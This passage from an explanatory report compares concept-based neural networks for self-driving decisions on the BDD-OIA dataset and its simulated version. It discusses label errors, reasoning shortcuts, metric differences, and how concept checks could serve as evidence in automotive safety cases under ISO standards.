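| Attention-based network (2026) | Actions and concepts | 70.7 | 38.4 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points and lowered its action score by three. Without the labels, the model predicted the same combination of concepts for some actions, regardless of the true combination.

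Concept labels made the actions of Xu and colleagues' network more accurate, especially left turns, whose score rose from 41.9 to 63.0. The gain almost disappeared in the 2026 network, so teams can't rely on concept labels to improve the accuracy of a network's actions.

The 2023 experiments came before bears, NeSyDM and the use of prototypes against reasoning shortcuts. Bears and NeSyDM make a model less certain of doubtful concepts, but this does not itself remove shortcuts, according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues. Calibration is therefore a fairer test of these two methods than the concept scores above. In the bears paper, Marconato and colleagues group the BDD-OIA concepts by the actions they affect, which could show an approver that a model's confidence is justified for moving forward but not for turning left.

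Prototypes do aim to correct the concepts, but the overview records that they did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

CBM-AUC's concept score is 62.1 in the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues but 34.2 in the 2026 paper. The 2023 score may be higher because its average also gives credit for recognising that a concept is absent. With such an average, a model that never reports a concept present in 7% of frames would score 0 for presence and about 96 for absence, an average of 48. If the 2023 scores were calculated this way, a score of 60 is much weaker than it looks.

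The models also start from different image features. Marconato and colleagues trained a small network on features from an existing object detector, while the 2026 paper adapted a network that labels every pixel. The frames can differ too. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a cleaned version of BDD-OIA that removes duplicates and frames with missing labels, reducing the training set from 16,082 frames to 7,946. It is therefore safest to compare results within a single paper.

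### Why concept labels fell short

The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that concept supervision prevents all reasoning shortcuts on the digit sums, the coloured shapes and the rendered 3D objects, but not on the driving dataset BDD-OIA. This standard is strict because a method fails if any shortcut remains. Possible causes of the failure on BDD-OIA are faulty labels, rare concepts, unlabelled combinations and small objects.

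The most direct evidence concerns faulty labels. In the 2023 experiments, concept labels stopped the model from merging concepts for every action except turning left. Marconato and colleagues blame poor annotation for this exception, because in many frames where the car could turn left, the concepts needed to allow the turn were labelled absent.

In the published counts, about 5,900 frames have the label "turn left", but the three concepts that can allow a left turn have at most 1,404 labels between them, whichever list of names is right. So under the added rule, the human concept labels contradict the action label in at least 76% of these frames, and no model can match both sets of labels there.

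BDD100K contains few turns, so Xu and colleagues merged turning left with changing to the left lane. Their list has three concepts that prevent a lane change but none, such as "left lane is free", that allows one. A frame with a free left lane can therefore have the label "turn left" and no concept that permits the move. More careful annotators could not fix this, but adding a concept or changing the rule might. Careless annotation may therefore not be the main reason for such mismatches.

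The disagreement over names could also affect the rules. Marconato and colleagues reprint the list by Xu and colleagues, in which "right-turn lane" has 6,081 labels. In the 2026 list, "obstacles on the right lane" has that count instead. If the 2026 list is correct and the code followed the older one, the rule for right turns would have counted an obstacle as a reason to turn. Anyone reusing the dataset should compare a few frames with their labels before basing rules on the labels.

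Human labels also contain ordinary mistakes. The 2026 paper shows a frame labelled as allowing a right turn even though snow, a pavement and a person are in the way.

Rarity explains many of the lowest scores. In the 2026 results, the nine concepts with fewer than 900 frames each scored between 0 and 29, while the twelve with more than 1,500 scored between 51 and 80. Three of the nine scored zero, including "obstacle: others", which had 163 frames. Above 1,500 frames, more examples made little difference. "Obstacle: person" scored 51 with 1,539 frames, and "traffic light is green" scored 54 with 4,838. More frames of the same kind would probably raise the score for riders but not help much with green lights.

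Unlabelled combinations of concepts are a weaker explanation for errors than the number of concepts suggests. The 21 concepts allow about two million combinations, but the rules treat them as three separate groups with 288, 64 and 64 combinations. The failure on left turns also appeared in the training frames, which all had concept labels, so missing combinations cannot explain it, though they may still cause errors in new scenes.

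The evidence on small objects is indirect. Traffic lights are usually small, yet "traffic light" as a reason to stop had the highest score in the 2026 results, at 80. "Road is clear", which depends on a large part of the image, scored 53. Xu and colleagues also tested a standard network on images shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. Its concept score was 18.0, not far below the 20.8 of their own network, which received images of 720 × 1280 pixels. But a model could be predicting a red light from a queue of stopped cars, so these scores do not show that it detects the light itself. Sorting the errors by object size would be a better test.

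Before training, a team can check its data for contradictions by applying its rules to the human concept labels and comparing the results with the action labels. On BDD-OIA, this check would have exposed the problem with left turns.

### Changing the rules in a simulator

Researchers cannot choose what BDD-OIA's scenes contain, which makes it hard to study the effects of faulty concepts under new rules. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore created SDD-OIA, a simulated version with the original actions, concepts and rules. Its generator selects an action, then a combination of concepts that leads to it, and renders a matching 3D traffic scene.

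They trained models under the original rules and tested them under the ambulance emergency rules described earlier. The table gives F1 scores averaged over 10 runs. The bottleneck model had concept labels for about 700 examples, covering nine safety-critical concepts such as "person" and "red light".

| Model | Action F1, original rules | Action F1, emergency rules | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
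| DeepProbLog | 80 | 62 | 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 72 | 46 |
| Bottleneck | 60 | 45 | 61 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 47 | 44 |
| Network built on CLIP | 90 | 81 | 43 |

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks give the clearest evidence, because developers can replace their rules without retraining the extractor. If both models had learned accurate concepts, they would have remained accurate under the new rules. Their scores of 80 and 82 under the original rules did not reveal that they confused concepts, because those confusions caused errors only after the rules changed.

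The other three models learned how to choose actions from the training data, so their lower scores may partly reflect the old rules. The bottleneck had the highest concept score but was already poor at choosing actions, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to its simple linear inference layer. The concept scores for the ordinary network and the CLIP model are less reliable because the researchers had to extract those models' concepts after training, which can add errors.

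Average concept quality did not predict how many points a model lost. Logic Tensor Networks had slightly worse concepts than DeepProbLog but lost 10 points instead of 18, although results varied considerably between runs. An average over four actions can also hide the most dangerous error, so for an ambulance, an approver should separately count how often the vehicle proceeds when a person is in its path.

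### Concepts as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), who both worked at the car parts supplier Continental, proposed using concept checks as part of that evidence. They argued that the methods recommended by ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, are not enough for neural networks.

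Their template divides the argument about the network into claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim about the network | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It performs safely on representative tests | Systematically collected test cases |
| It is robust | Tests with relevant changes to the input |
| It uses the essential concepts | Analysis of its internal concepts, with further training if they are poor |
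| It reasons sensibly | Rules extracted from the network, or formal verification of rules that experts supply |

A network that classifies speed limit signs should tell digits apart. A pedestrian detector should work equally well whatever colour clothes people are wearing, and most heads it detects should belong to pedestrians. Engineers would write such expectations as formal rules, use a solver to check whether the network follows them, and retrain it if it doesn't.

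The method works without a bottleneck. Engineers train a small linear detector to find a concept in the outputs of one hidden layer. The detector's accuracy indicates how clearly the network represents the concept. Engineers can also measure how much the final answer would change if those outputs shifted slightly in the concept's direction. Both measurements matter because a network may represent a digit without using it to reach its answer.

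Schwalbe and Schels tried the first measurement on a network that classified 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. Their best detector for the digit "3" had an average overlap of only 0.47 with the digit's true position, where 1 is perfect. The result depended heavily on how they trained the detector, and the same method scored 0.09 without a preliminary training step. A low score may therefore come from a bad detector even when the network has learned the concept, and a safety case would have to rule out this possibility.

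Newer standards cover more of the problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. A reasoning shortcut fits this description well, because no component has failed and the model does what its training rewarded. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. Under either standard, a developer could offer concept tests as supporting evidence, but would still have to show that the tested concepts cover the relevant hazards.

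Schwalbe and Schels left pedestrian detection for future work. Their paper is a supplier's proposal with a small demonstration, not a completed safety case for a vehicle.
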